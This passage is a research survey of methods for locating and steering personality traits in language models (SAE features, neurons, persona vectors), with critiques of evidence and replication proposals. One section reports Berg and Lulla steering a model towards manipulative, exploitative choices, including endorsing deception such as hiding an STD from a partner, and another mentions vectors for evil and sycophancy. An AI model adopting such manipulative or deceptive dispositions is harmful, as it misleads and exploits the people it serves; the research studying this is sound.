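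For these accuracy figures, Courtis and Hu describe 200 trials of 20 comparisons for each trait, and count a result as correct only if the judge picks the steered text more than 80 per cent of the time. If they applied this rule to each trial, a judge guessing at random would pass only about 0.13 per cent of trials. The 50 per cent for openness would therefore be much better than guessing, although it is still the weakest result.

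The conscientiousness figure may be too high. The judges' description of conscientiousness includes "work-related experiences", so a judge could pick the post about work without noticing whether its author was careful. In the printed example, the steered writer finds spreadsheets soothing, which is both about work and fairly conscientious. The printed example for high extraversion is less convincing because its writer enjoys a blog as "a creative outlet" and experiments with writing styles, which sounds more like openness. Courtis and Hu expect some mixing between traits but did not measure it.

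### Why might openness be hard to steer?

Courtis and Hu suggest that language models already write in an open, curious way, which leaves little room to increase openness. This fits the steering test, where the unsteered model already described being immersed in art, but not TRAIT, where the unsteered openness score had plenty of room to rise.

Another possible explanation is that the grid search rewarded text about openness instead of text by an open person. Courtis and Hu acknowledge that the embedding measure can confuse the two. Openness was one of the two traits with the largest gains in embedding similarity, yet the judges found its steering hardest to detect. Steering down also produced text closer to the high-openness references than steering up did.

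They also infer that the model represents extraversion compactly and spreads openness over many features, because the best setting for extraversion used 13 features (nine added, four subtracted) and the best for openness used 25, all added. The single-feature results on TRAIT are consistent with this, since one feature shifted extraversion a good deal and openness hardly at all.

But conscientiousness needed 39 features and was the easiest trait to detect. The counts come from one search per trait over randomly generated text, and 25 was the upper end of the range in the first round. Repeating the search might give quite different counts.

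Strong steering also damaged the text. In a series of neuroticism examples, Courtis and Hu kept the strength of the subtracted features at −8 and varied the strength of the added ones. At 0 the writer watches the sunset and reflects, at 10 they worry about bills, at 20 they make a sensible plan to talk to their boss, and at 30 the text stops making sense. The anxiety is clearest at 10, even though the search found that the best strength for neuroticism was 18 to 20.

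### Dark traits and the choice of features

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) looked for features of the Dark Triad of Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others), narcissism and psychopathy. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 140 statements from four published questionnaires. The model responded to each statement in two or three sentences, once as a manipulative person and once as a kind, ethical one. Answers that only agreed or disagreed had given no useful contrast.

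Both responses are about the same statement, so this design controls for topic better than the status updates do. The responses can still differ in other ways, since the model writes each one freely under a different persona.

Berg and Lulla steered with the three features that best marked the manipulative responses. For comparison, they chose three others by searching the features' written labels for words such as "narcissistic". They tested both sets on the Short Dark Triad questionnaire and on 12 vignettes of their own, such as whether to claim credit for a team's work. Scores range from 1 to 5, and higher scores are darker.

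| Condition | Questionnaire | Vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.56 | 1.38 |
| Features from the contrast | 3.31 | 2.15 |
| Features from the label search | 2.96 | 1.33 |
| Manipulative persona prompt | 4.66 | 4.83 |

The features from the label search changed how the model described itself but not what it chose, while those from the contrast changed both. This supports Zhang and colleagues' decision to search by comparing behaviour. However, the comparison was not entirely fair, because Berg and Lulla chose the number of features and the steering strength using the same questionnaire and vignettes, apparently with the contrast features, and then used those settings for the label-search features too.

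They report a Cohen's d of 10.62 for the rise of 0.77 points in the vignette score, where psychologists usually call 0.8 large:

0.77 / √((0.05² + 0.09²) / 2) ≈ 10.6

The standard deviations are tiny because they come from five runs of one model on the same 12 vignettes. They measure how much the model's scores vary when it repeats the test, and would probably be much larger across different vignettes. A rise of 0.77 on a five-point scale is substantial but not extraordinary.

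### Exploitation without deception?

Steering made the model much more exploitative. Its scores for taking credit for the team's work and for reporting a colleague's error to get ahead both rose from 2 to 4. But its score stayed at 1 on the two vignettes that Berg and Lulla classed as deception, which involve letting a colleague take the blame and hiding a car's defect from a buyer. Its answers also stayed the same in a game where it knows the payoffs of two options and advises another player which to choose. Berg and Lulla suggest that exploitation and deception may rely on different mechanisms, and that safety training may have protected the model against deception in particular.

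The game is poor evidence for this, because the manipulative prompt didn't change the answers either. Under that prompt, the 12 vignettes add up to 58 points. The ten vignettes not about deception can supply at most 50, so the two deception vignettes must have scored at least 8 out of 10. The model had become willing to deceive in the vignettes, but the game didn't detect this. When Berg and Lulla swapped the payoffs of the two options, the model kept recommending the same one, so its advice seems not to have depended on the payoffs.

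That leaves two vignettes. But steering also made the model endorse hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner, and let a misunderstanding continue to its own advantage. Berg and Lulla classify the first as a moral dilemma and the second as exploitation, but many people would call both deceptive.

Their figures contradict their claim that the three features reinforce one another, with a combined effect larger than the sum of the separate ones. Separately, the features raise the vignette score by 0.19, 0.34 and 0.32, which adds up to 0.85, but together they raise it by 0.77. Some individual vignettes did shift much more under the combination. There is better evidence that the features do different things. The manipulation feature, for example, increased exploitation but not aggression.

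### Thousands of neurons instead of one feature

Before these SAE searches, Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, had worked with single neurons. They built a set of 180,000 items, each a personality description and a question about a situation. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered the questions under descriptions of opposite poles. For each neuron, they calculated the share of the generated tokens on which it was active, and took the difference:

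δ = Pr_high − Pr_low

They kept the neurons with a difference of more than 10 percentage points in either direction. This difference is much like the frequency difference for matched pairs, except that it counts tokens in the model's own answers instead of sentences it reads. They kept about 20,000 neurons, apparently for each trait, or roughly 4 per cent of the model's neurons. We would expect such a large number if a trait's direction involves many neurons, as the superposition hypothesis suggests.

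To make the model more extraverted, Deng and colleagues switch off the introversion neurons and raise each extraversion neuron by

1.4 · a₉₅ · f(δ), where f(δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(|δ| − 0.15)))

Here a₉₅ is the 95th percentile of the neuron's activations, which is high but within its normal range. The push is 0.53 times a₉₅ for a neuron that just passes the threshold (δ = 0.10) and 1.14 times a₉₅ for one with δ = 0.30. This weighting keeps the text fluent by relying less on neurons that are loosely related to the trait.

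ChatGPT rated the steered answers from 1 to 5 at each pole, and the table shows the sum of the two ratings. P2 is the prompting method from the TRAIT comparison.

| Trait | Neurons | P2 | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 9.64 | 9.68 | 9.87 |
| Conscientiousness | 9.25 | 9.24 | 9.23 |
| Extraversion | 9.86 | 9.46 | 9.86 |
| Neuroticism | 9.92 | 9.54 | 9.42 |
| Openness | 8.50 | 9.21 | 9.66 |

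Neuron steering works well for most traits but again works worst for openness. Openness also has the lowest score in two of the three other models that Deng and colleagues tested, and in the third it is only 0.03 above the lowest. In the fine-tuning column, the same base model scored 9.66 for openness with the same judge. The model can evidently express openness and the judge can detect it, so the difficulty is in finding the right neurons or adjusting them well.

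Activating the conscientiousness neurons improved the model's scores on every general benchmark that Deng and colleagues tried, because the model explained its answers in more detail. Activating the neuroticism neurons lowered the scores most, and the answers became anxious and unsure. These effects make it more likely that some of the changes on SocialEval also reflect how well the model takes tests in general.

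### Directions without a dictionary

Other researchers look for a single direction per trait instead of using neurons or SAEs. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated method. The pipeline takes a trait's name and description, generates prompts that elicit opposite behaviours, and computes the difference in activity between the two kinds of response. The researchers concentrated on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), and also tried politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. None of the seven is a Big Five trait.

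They did run a test that has not yet been run on the Big Five features. They gave the model instructions that encouraged or discouraged a trait to varying degrees and measured the vector's activity before the model began to answer. High activity predicted an answer that showed the trait. This test comes closer to measuring a disposition than steering does, because nobody adds the vector to the model. But the instructions set the persona, so the vector may have tracked what the model had just read.

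Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, used degrees of a trait instead of two opposite groups. They had Llama 3.3 70B complete a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, from Tony Soprano to Hermione Granger. They then gave the model each character's self-description, recorded its activations as it answered ten unrelated questions, and fitted a linear regression:

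s = w · a + b

Here s is a trait score, a is the average activation of all characters with that score, and w is the trait's direction. The directions worked well as probes, which are tools for reading a trait from the activations. They cleanly separated adjectives not used in the fitting that describe the trait's high and low poles.

They were less dependable as steering vectors. When the model had to pick five of ten statements about itself, the best vector moved its choices steadily from introverted to extraverted. But adding a description of an extraverted character to the prompt eliminated this effect, and the vector barely changed free-form answers. One possible reason is that Frising and Balcells added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, whereas Zhang and colleagues presumably add theirs at every token.

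Reading a trait and changing it may also require different directions. *The Steerable Self*, a paper on the ICML machine-learning conference's website, compares three kinds of intervention on small Llama models. Activation addition, which adds the difference between two average activations as CAA does, gave the most consistent results for both increasing and decreasing traits, and raised judges' scores by about 25 per cent at the best layer. Neither steering with probes nor directional ablation, which removes a direction from the activations, shifted behaviour reliably.

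A good probe can be a poor steering vector. As a toy example, suppose the first entry of an activation vector is trait plus topic, and the second is topic alone.

| Text | Trait | Topic | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| High 2 | 1 | 2 | (3, 2) |
| Low 1 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Low 2 | 0 | 2 | (2, 2) |

The first entry minus the second predicts the trait perfectly, so the probe's direction is (1, −1). Adding this direction to an activation also lowers the topic. The difference between the averages is (2, 1) − (1, 1) = (1, 0), which raises the trait and leaves the topic unchanged.

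The difference between averages is correct only because each topic occurs equally often in the high and low texts. If both high texts had topic 2 and both low texts had topic 0, the difference would be (3, 0 + 2) − (0, 0) = (3, 2), which changes the topic twice as much as the trait. Matched situations should therefore help both researchers who use mean differences and those who count SAE features.

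### Where the results converge

Three of the studies steer all five traits and report results that allow a ranking.

| Study | Contrast | What they steer | Strongest trait | Weakest trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Two reactions to the same situation | One SAE feature | Neuroticism | Openness |
| Courtis and Hu | Status updates and persona prompts | Several SAE features | Conscientiousness | Openness |
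| Deng and colleagues | Answers under opposite descriptions | About 20,000 neurons | Neuroticism | Openness |

The searches agree most clearly on openness, which gives weak results across different contrasts, components and tests. The trait may be too varied for these methods, since its facets range from daydreaming to political values. But the model must represent something relevant, because CAA did shift its openness scores on TRAIT.

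Neuroticism gives good results in all three studies, but Sheta's *Not Neurotic Enough!* found that it resisted steering in both directions in small Llama models, while agreeableness and extraversion responded best. The models' size or training may explain the difference, but no one has tested this. The paper's abstract is worded much like that of *The Steerable Self*, so the two probably describe one project.

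The studies also differ on where in the network personality lies. Deng and colleagues found personality neurons mostly in the deeper layers. Frising and Balcells could read traits best in the middle and late layers, while *The Steerable Self* points to early and middle ones, as do the features from matched pairs. These results need not conflict, because the layer where a trait is easiest to read may not be the best place to change it. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) chooses a layer for each trait instead of fixing one in advance.

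It is also unclear how separate the traits are. The five directions Frising and Balcells found are nearly perpendicular, which suggests that researchers could adjust each one independently. Deng and colleagues combined traits in a few examples, including a party guest who is both excited and nervous about approaching an influential stranger. But *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) warns that steering one trait changes the activations that the next trait's vector acts on, and that the text can become incoherent. Its remedy is to fit each new vector to activations that the earlier vectors have already shifted.

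### Has anyone tested whether matching helps?

None of these studies compares matched with unmatched pairs in its main experiments, and neither do Zhang and colleagues. The argument for matching is sound, but the practical benefit of matching remains unmeasured. We can't infer it by comparing the studies' results, because the studies also differ in dictionary, layer, number of features and test. Handa, Wu and colleagues, in *Personality Manipulation as a Cognitive Probe in Large Language Models*, compare prompting, fine-tuning and steering on one dataset with balanced high and low responses. To test matching, researchers would instead have to keep the method the same and vary the data.

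The closest comparison comes from Berg and Lulla, who repeated their search with 15 scenarios they had written themselves, each with a kind response and a dark one, much like matched pairs. Two of the top five dark features were the same as in the questionnaire search, the first, which concerns manipulation, and another labelled "Whatever it takes". That is far more overlap than chance would produce among tens of thousands of features. However, of the three features they used for steering, only the manipulation feature reached the top five in the second search. The choice of material therefore matters, but the result doesn't show whether matching does, because the first search also held the statement constant and the second used far fewer examples.

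A direct test would be easy with the existing sentences. Researchers could divide a trait's situation categories into two halves and run the search twice with the high sentences from one half, comparing them first with the low reactions to the same situations and then with the low reactions from the other half. Simply shuffling the pairs would not change the result, because the frequency difference depends only on the total counts at each pole.

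This would probably underestimate the benefit, because a random division is unlikely to put all the parties on one side and all the libraries on the other. In a third search, Qwen could write the high and low sentences without being given a situation, so that extraverts appear in whatever settings it usually chooses for them. The researchers would then steer the model with the candidates from all three lists. If matching works as intended, a larger share of candidates from the matched list than from the other two should change the model's choices on TRAIT.

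## Would the same features appear with another dictionary, model or persona?

All the evidence about the five features comes from one language model and one set of SAEs. Zhang and colleagues don't report repeating the search with another dictionary or model. Courtis and Hu used a different SAE on the same model, but it was for another layer. Other research on SAEs gives some idea of what a repeat search would find.

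### Training the dictionary again

An SAE starts with random weights that depend on a number called a seed. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, but many different sets of weights are local minima, where no small change reduces the loss further. A different seed can therefore lead to a different dictionary.

To measure the difference, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the small model Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different seeds. Each had 32,768 features, as many as each SAE in the personality search. They paired every feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the overall cosine similarity was as high as possible. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and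 matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 on each.

In the Pythia experiment, SAEs trained with different seeds shared only 42 per cent of their features. Larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, shared 30 per cent. Adding more seeds to the Pythia experiment helped only a little. With nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

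Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, reported a more favourable result from 96 SAEs for one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. About 52 per cent of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and 10 per cent were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5 per cent. These SAEs had half as many features as the Pythia SAEs, and the researchers compared only decoder directions, which makes a match easier.

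If each of the five personality features had a 30 per cent chance of reappearing in a new set of SAEs, independently of the others, we would expect to find one or two of them, and would find all five 0.2 per cent of the time. If the chance were 75 per cent, we would expect to find about four, and would find all five 24 per cent of the time.

However, these five features may be more or less likely than average to reappear. In GPT-2, stable features more often responded to phrases and broad meanings, and unstable ones to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. A feature for a trait should therefore be more likely than average to reappear. This is harder to predict for the conscientiousness feature, which is active almost only on full stops. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stability increased with depth in GPT-2, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in early layers. If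 the same holds here, the openness and conscientiousness features, at layers 6 and 7 of 32, are the least likely of the five to reappear.

### A missing feature can leave its direction behind

If a feature fails to reappear, the new dictionary may still represent the same information with a different set of directions. Suppose that one SAE has three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another has these three:

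r₁ = (2, 2, 1) / 3, r₂ = (−2, 1, 2) / 3, r₃ = (1, −2, 2) / 3

No feature in the first set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any in the second, so none of them match at the 0.7 threshold. But both sets cover the whole space, and we can rebuild the first axis exactly:

(1, 0, 0) = ⅔ r₁ − ⅔ r₂ + ⅓ r₃

Researchers searching for single features would miss this direction in the second dictionary, although they could still steer along it by combining features. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other SAEs, but the unstable features in each SAE together covered nearly the same subspace.

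Seed dependence doesn't invalidate the steering results, because adding the neuroticism direction to the residual stream has the same effect on the model whether or not another SAE contains it. But it would cast doubt on the idea that this direction is a natural unit of the model. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

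Good evidence also suggests that many SAE features are more than accidents of training. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the SAE's reconstruction and passed the result back to GPT-2. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They also pooled features from several SAEs and built a dictionary from the most reproducible ones. This dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as a standard SAE. Searching a pooled dictionary for personality features would make the results less dependent on one seed.

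More training data helps too, but good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE was trained on enough. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. SAEs trained on much less data reconstructed the activations almost as well, but only 2 per cent of features strictly matched the reference after training on 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent after 50 million.

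### When a narrower feature takes a broad feature's place

A trait feature might also depend on the dictionary because of feature absorption, in which a broad feature stays inactive in cases that a narrower feature covers. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a feature for numbers that stops activating on dates and percentages once the SAE has separate features for them.

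The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose that kindness has the direction (1, 0) and comforting someone adds (0, 1), so that a sentence about comforting gives the vector (1, 1). An SAE can encode it in two ways:

| Active features | Error | Sum of values |
|---|---|---|
| Kindness = 1, comforting = 1 | 0 | 2 |
| One combined feature along (0.71, 0.71) = 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |

The combined feature has a lower penalty, so training tends to produce it. The kindness feature then activates on other kind acts but not when someone comforts a friend. In an SAE that keeps only the K strongest features, the combined feature also leaves room for another feature. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2024) produced this pattern in a toy model and proved that absorption lowers the loss when a narrower concept occurs only together with a broader one.

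Traits have this kind of structure, since comforting, forgiving and giving way are all forms of agreeableness. Absorption might explain why the agreeableness feature is active in only 202 of the 500 high sentences. Or the feature might respond to a set of kind words, which many of the other 298 sentences lack. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could look for features that are active in those 298 sentences and whose directions overlap with the agreeableness direction. If absorption is the cause, such features should exist, and steering with them should also make the model more agreeable.

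Absorption would also complicate tests that remove a trait feature to see whether the model's ordinary choices change. If narrower features carry part of the trait, removing the broad feature would leave that part in place. A larger training set may not solve this, because Ghosh and colleagues found that more data did not consistently reduce absorption.

### Would random features do as well?

A search through a million features might find some that look like traits even if the SAE had learned very little. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests how much the learning matters by comparing ordinary SAEs with versions in which the encoder or decoder keeps its random starting values while the rest trains. When a classifier recognised concepts from five features, these versions did only 3 to 8 per cent worse than fully trained SAEs. A version whose decoder directions could change only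 slightly reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, and sometimes better.

Recognising a concept from a few features is similar to the first stage of the personality search, so a partly random SAE might also produce candidates with frequency differences above 80. Running the search on one would show how many. If these candidates shifted the model's choices as much as the trained dictionary's do, training the dictionary would have contributed little to the results.

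Reproducibility is a more demanding test. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 model with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, but the share of stable features fell sharply. With a trained GPT-2, a large group of stable features remained across a wide range of matching thresholds. This supports the view that SAEs find real structure in trained models, though it doesn't show that any particular feature represents a trait.

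Steering needs a random comparison as well, because a large enough push in almost any direction can change what a model writes. The control should have the same length as the trait vector v:

v_random = ‖v‖ · u

where ‖v‖ is the length of v and u is a direction of length 1. Without equal lengths, a stronger effect might only reflect a stronger push. The easiest choice for u is a completely random direction, but in 4,096 dimensions its cosine similarity with any given feature is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The model may largely ignore such a direction. Randomly chosen SAE features from the same layer are a tougher control, because they lie along directions in which the activations vary.

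The July appendices report neither kind, and Zhang and colleagues did not match the length of the CAA vectors to that of their own.

The missing control matters more for TRAIT results where steering moved the score towards 0.5. Every item has two high options and two low ones, so a model that chose at random would score 0.5. Steering that only made the model's choices more random would therefore move its score towards 0.5, whatever the trait.

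| Trait | Unsteered score | Shift that careless choices could help to explain | Shift they couldn't explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.705 | −0.077 | +0.079 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.870 | −0.040 | +0.035 |
| Extraversion | 0.446 | First 0.054 of +0.215 | Rest of +0.215, and −0.049 |
| Neuroticism | 0.212 | +0.230 | −0.110 |

The largest shift in the table, towards high neuroticism, is in the direction we would expect from careless choices. But to produce all of it, the model would have to pick at random on about 80 per cent of the items:

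0.212 + 0.80 × (0.5 − 0.212) ≈ 0.44

This is unlikely, because 96 per cent of its answers were coherent and named an option. It also wouldn't explain why negative steering halved the score. Random features would probably produce much weaker results than the neuroticism and extraversion features. The conscientiousness result most needs the control, because its spread was only 0.075.

A trait feature would have a one in a hundred chance of having a larger spread than each of 99 random features from its layer by luck. This assumes nobody chose the trait feature for its benchmark score. If researchers had picked the best of 28 features, they would need to compare it with the best of 28 random ones.

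### Does each feature change only its own trait?

A full test would measure the spread between positive and negative steering for each of the five features on each of the five traits, giving 25 results. The TRAIT results that Zhang and colleagues published cover each feature only on its own trait. Their steering tests can't supply the other 20 results, because they tested each candidate only on the questions for its own trait.

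A feature specific to conscientiousness would have one large entry in its row, while a feature for favourable behaviour in general would also raise agreeableness and lower neuroticism. The columns would show whether each trait's own feature shifts it the most. The openness feature shifts openness by only 0.027, so one of the other four could easily shift it more. Some effect on other traits would be acceptable, since the five traits are not completely independent in people.

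In the SocialEval results, three features for supposedly different traits lower the same three abilities as steering goes from negative to positive, which hints at leakage.

| Ability | Agreeableness feature | Extraversion feature | Neuroticism feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail management | 0.537 → 0.365 | 0.574 → 0.412 | 0.630 → 0.491 |
| Goal regulation | 0.407 → 0.352 | 0.453 → 0.289 | 0.453 → 0.352 |
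| Decision-making | 0.493 → 0.417 | 0.544 → 0.455 | 0.471 → 0.419 |

None of the nine changes is large enough to be convincing alone, and they are not independent because each row uses the same items. Zhang and colleagues also chose which abilities to report. Still, the pattern suggests that the three features may have something in common. This could be emotional language, since their most active tokens include "empathy", "enthusiasm" and "feel". Steering away from it might make the model more matter-of-fact, and so better at questions about details and plans. The missing TRAIT scores would help show whether steering each feature also affects the traits linked to the others.

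### The same trait under another persona

Most methods extract a trait's direction while the model acts as its usual assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML 2026) repeats the extraction with prompts that give the model other personas. The same trait, such as assertiveness, had a materially different representation depending on the persona. These differences were consistent across traits and personas, and they corresponded to differences in how steering changed the model's behaviour and how well probes worked.

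An SAE feature's direction is fixed, but a persona can change which features are active when the model processes trait-related text. A direction that works for the assistant may also work less well for another character. This could partly explain why the features have clearer effects on TRAIT, where the model advises a user, than on SocialEval, where it plays a character. The two benchmarks differ in many other ways, so confirming this would require a direct test.

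Researchers could repeat TRAIT while the model plays personas such as a strict sergeant, a shy student and a cheerful nurse. They could also put each persona's description before both sentences in every matched pair and run the search again, taking each feature's maximum only over the tokens after the description.

### Other models, languages and traits

Nobody has reported running the matched-pair search on any model other than the DeepSeek model, which has 8 billion parameters and is small by current standards. Lan and colleagues, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that the spaces covered by SAE features are similar across different language models. That makes it plausible that other models represent similar information about personality, but not that each has a single feature for extraversion.

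Zhang and colleagues used only English, and they acknowledge that they studied only one system of traits, the Big Five. Their only published use of the method outside that system is the small January study of individualism and collectivism. They say they found numerous candidate features there, and they print short excerpts for two, at layers 8 and 22.

In the excerpts, the model's answer without steering is that independence and interdependence are both crucial but interdependence matters more. Positive steering with either feature shifts the answer towards independence and self-reliance. Negative steering makes little difference, mainly removing the remark that both are crucial.

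They also show the model's stated opinion changing on a question about independence, but the study doesn't test what the model would choose when, for example, a family obligation conflicts with a job offer. It also has no benchmark scores, valid rates or random controls. The study suggests that the search can produce usable directions for another subject, but it is much weaker evidence than the TRAIT results.

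### A replication that could fail

A good replication would vary one thing at a time and state in advance what would count as failure.

| What changes | Comparison | Result that would count against the original claim |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Four new SAEs for each of layers 6, 7, 9, 12 and 13 | Most new SAEs have no feature that shifts the trait |
| Dictionary | SAEs with random decoder directions at the same layers | Their best features shift TRAIT choices as much |
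| Steering direction | 99 random features per layer, with vectors of equal length | Several have as large a spread as the trait feature |
| Trait | Each feature on all 5,000 Big Five items | A feature shifts another trait as much as its own |
| Persona | TRAIT with ten different characters | The effect disappears or reverses for several of them |
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B | The search finds no effective features in most of them |
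| Situations | Categories left out of the search, and pairs written by people | The frequency difference largely disappears |

The new SAEs should use at least as much training data as the originals. Researchers should repeat the whole search on each one, using a fixed rule to choose a feature, such as the largest spread on 200 TRAIT items, and then measure that feature's effect on the remaining items. They should report separately whether the new SAE has a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original, and whether the search finds any feature with a similar effect. If the effect returns without the direction, the trait is steerable, but not only through the original feature.

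Researchers can't use cosine similarity to compare features from different models, because the models' residual streams have different coordinates. They would have to compare which sentences activate the features and which choices the features change. Llama-3.1-8B is a sensible model to try first, since it has the same architecture as the DeepSeek model and its own published SAEs. Testing Gemma and Qwen would show whether the result extends beyond the Llama family.

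Published SAEs may also share a random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Sharing a seed could make features look more consistent across SAEs than they are. Comparing the three versions of the DeepSeek SAEs, which were trained on different kinds of text, is a quick way to check whether a feature depends on the dictionary, but researchers should first find out whether those versions share a seed too.

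For a test in another language, Chinese is the obvious choice, because both the Q-sort and SocialEval's original stories are available in it.

Much of this work needs no new SAEs. Filling in the five-by-five table takes 50,000 answers, because each of the five features is steered in two directions on 5,000 items. Testing 99 random features at each of the five layers, in both directions and on 200 items for the relevant trait, takes another 198,000. Both tests are manageable with an 8-billion-parameter model, and researchers should run them first, because a feature that fails either one may not be worth looking for in another dictionary.
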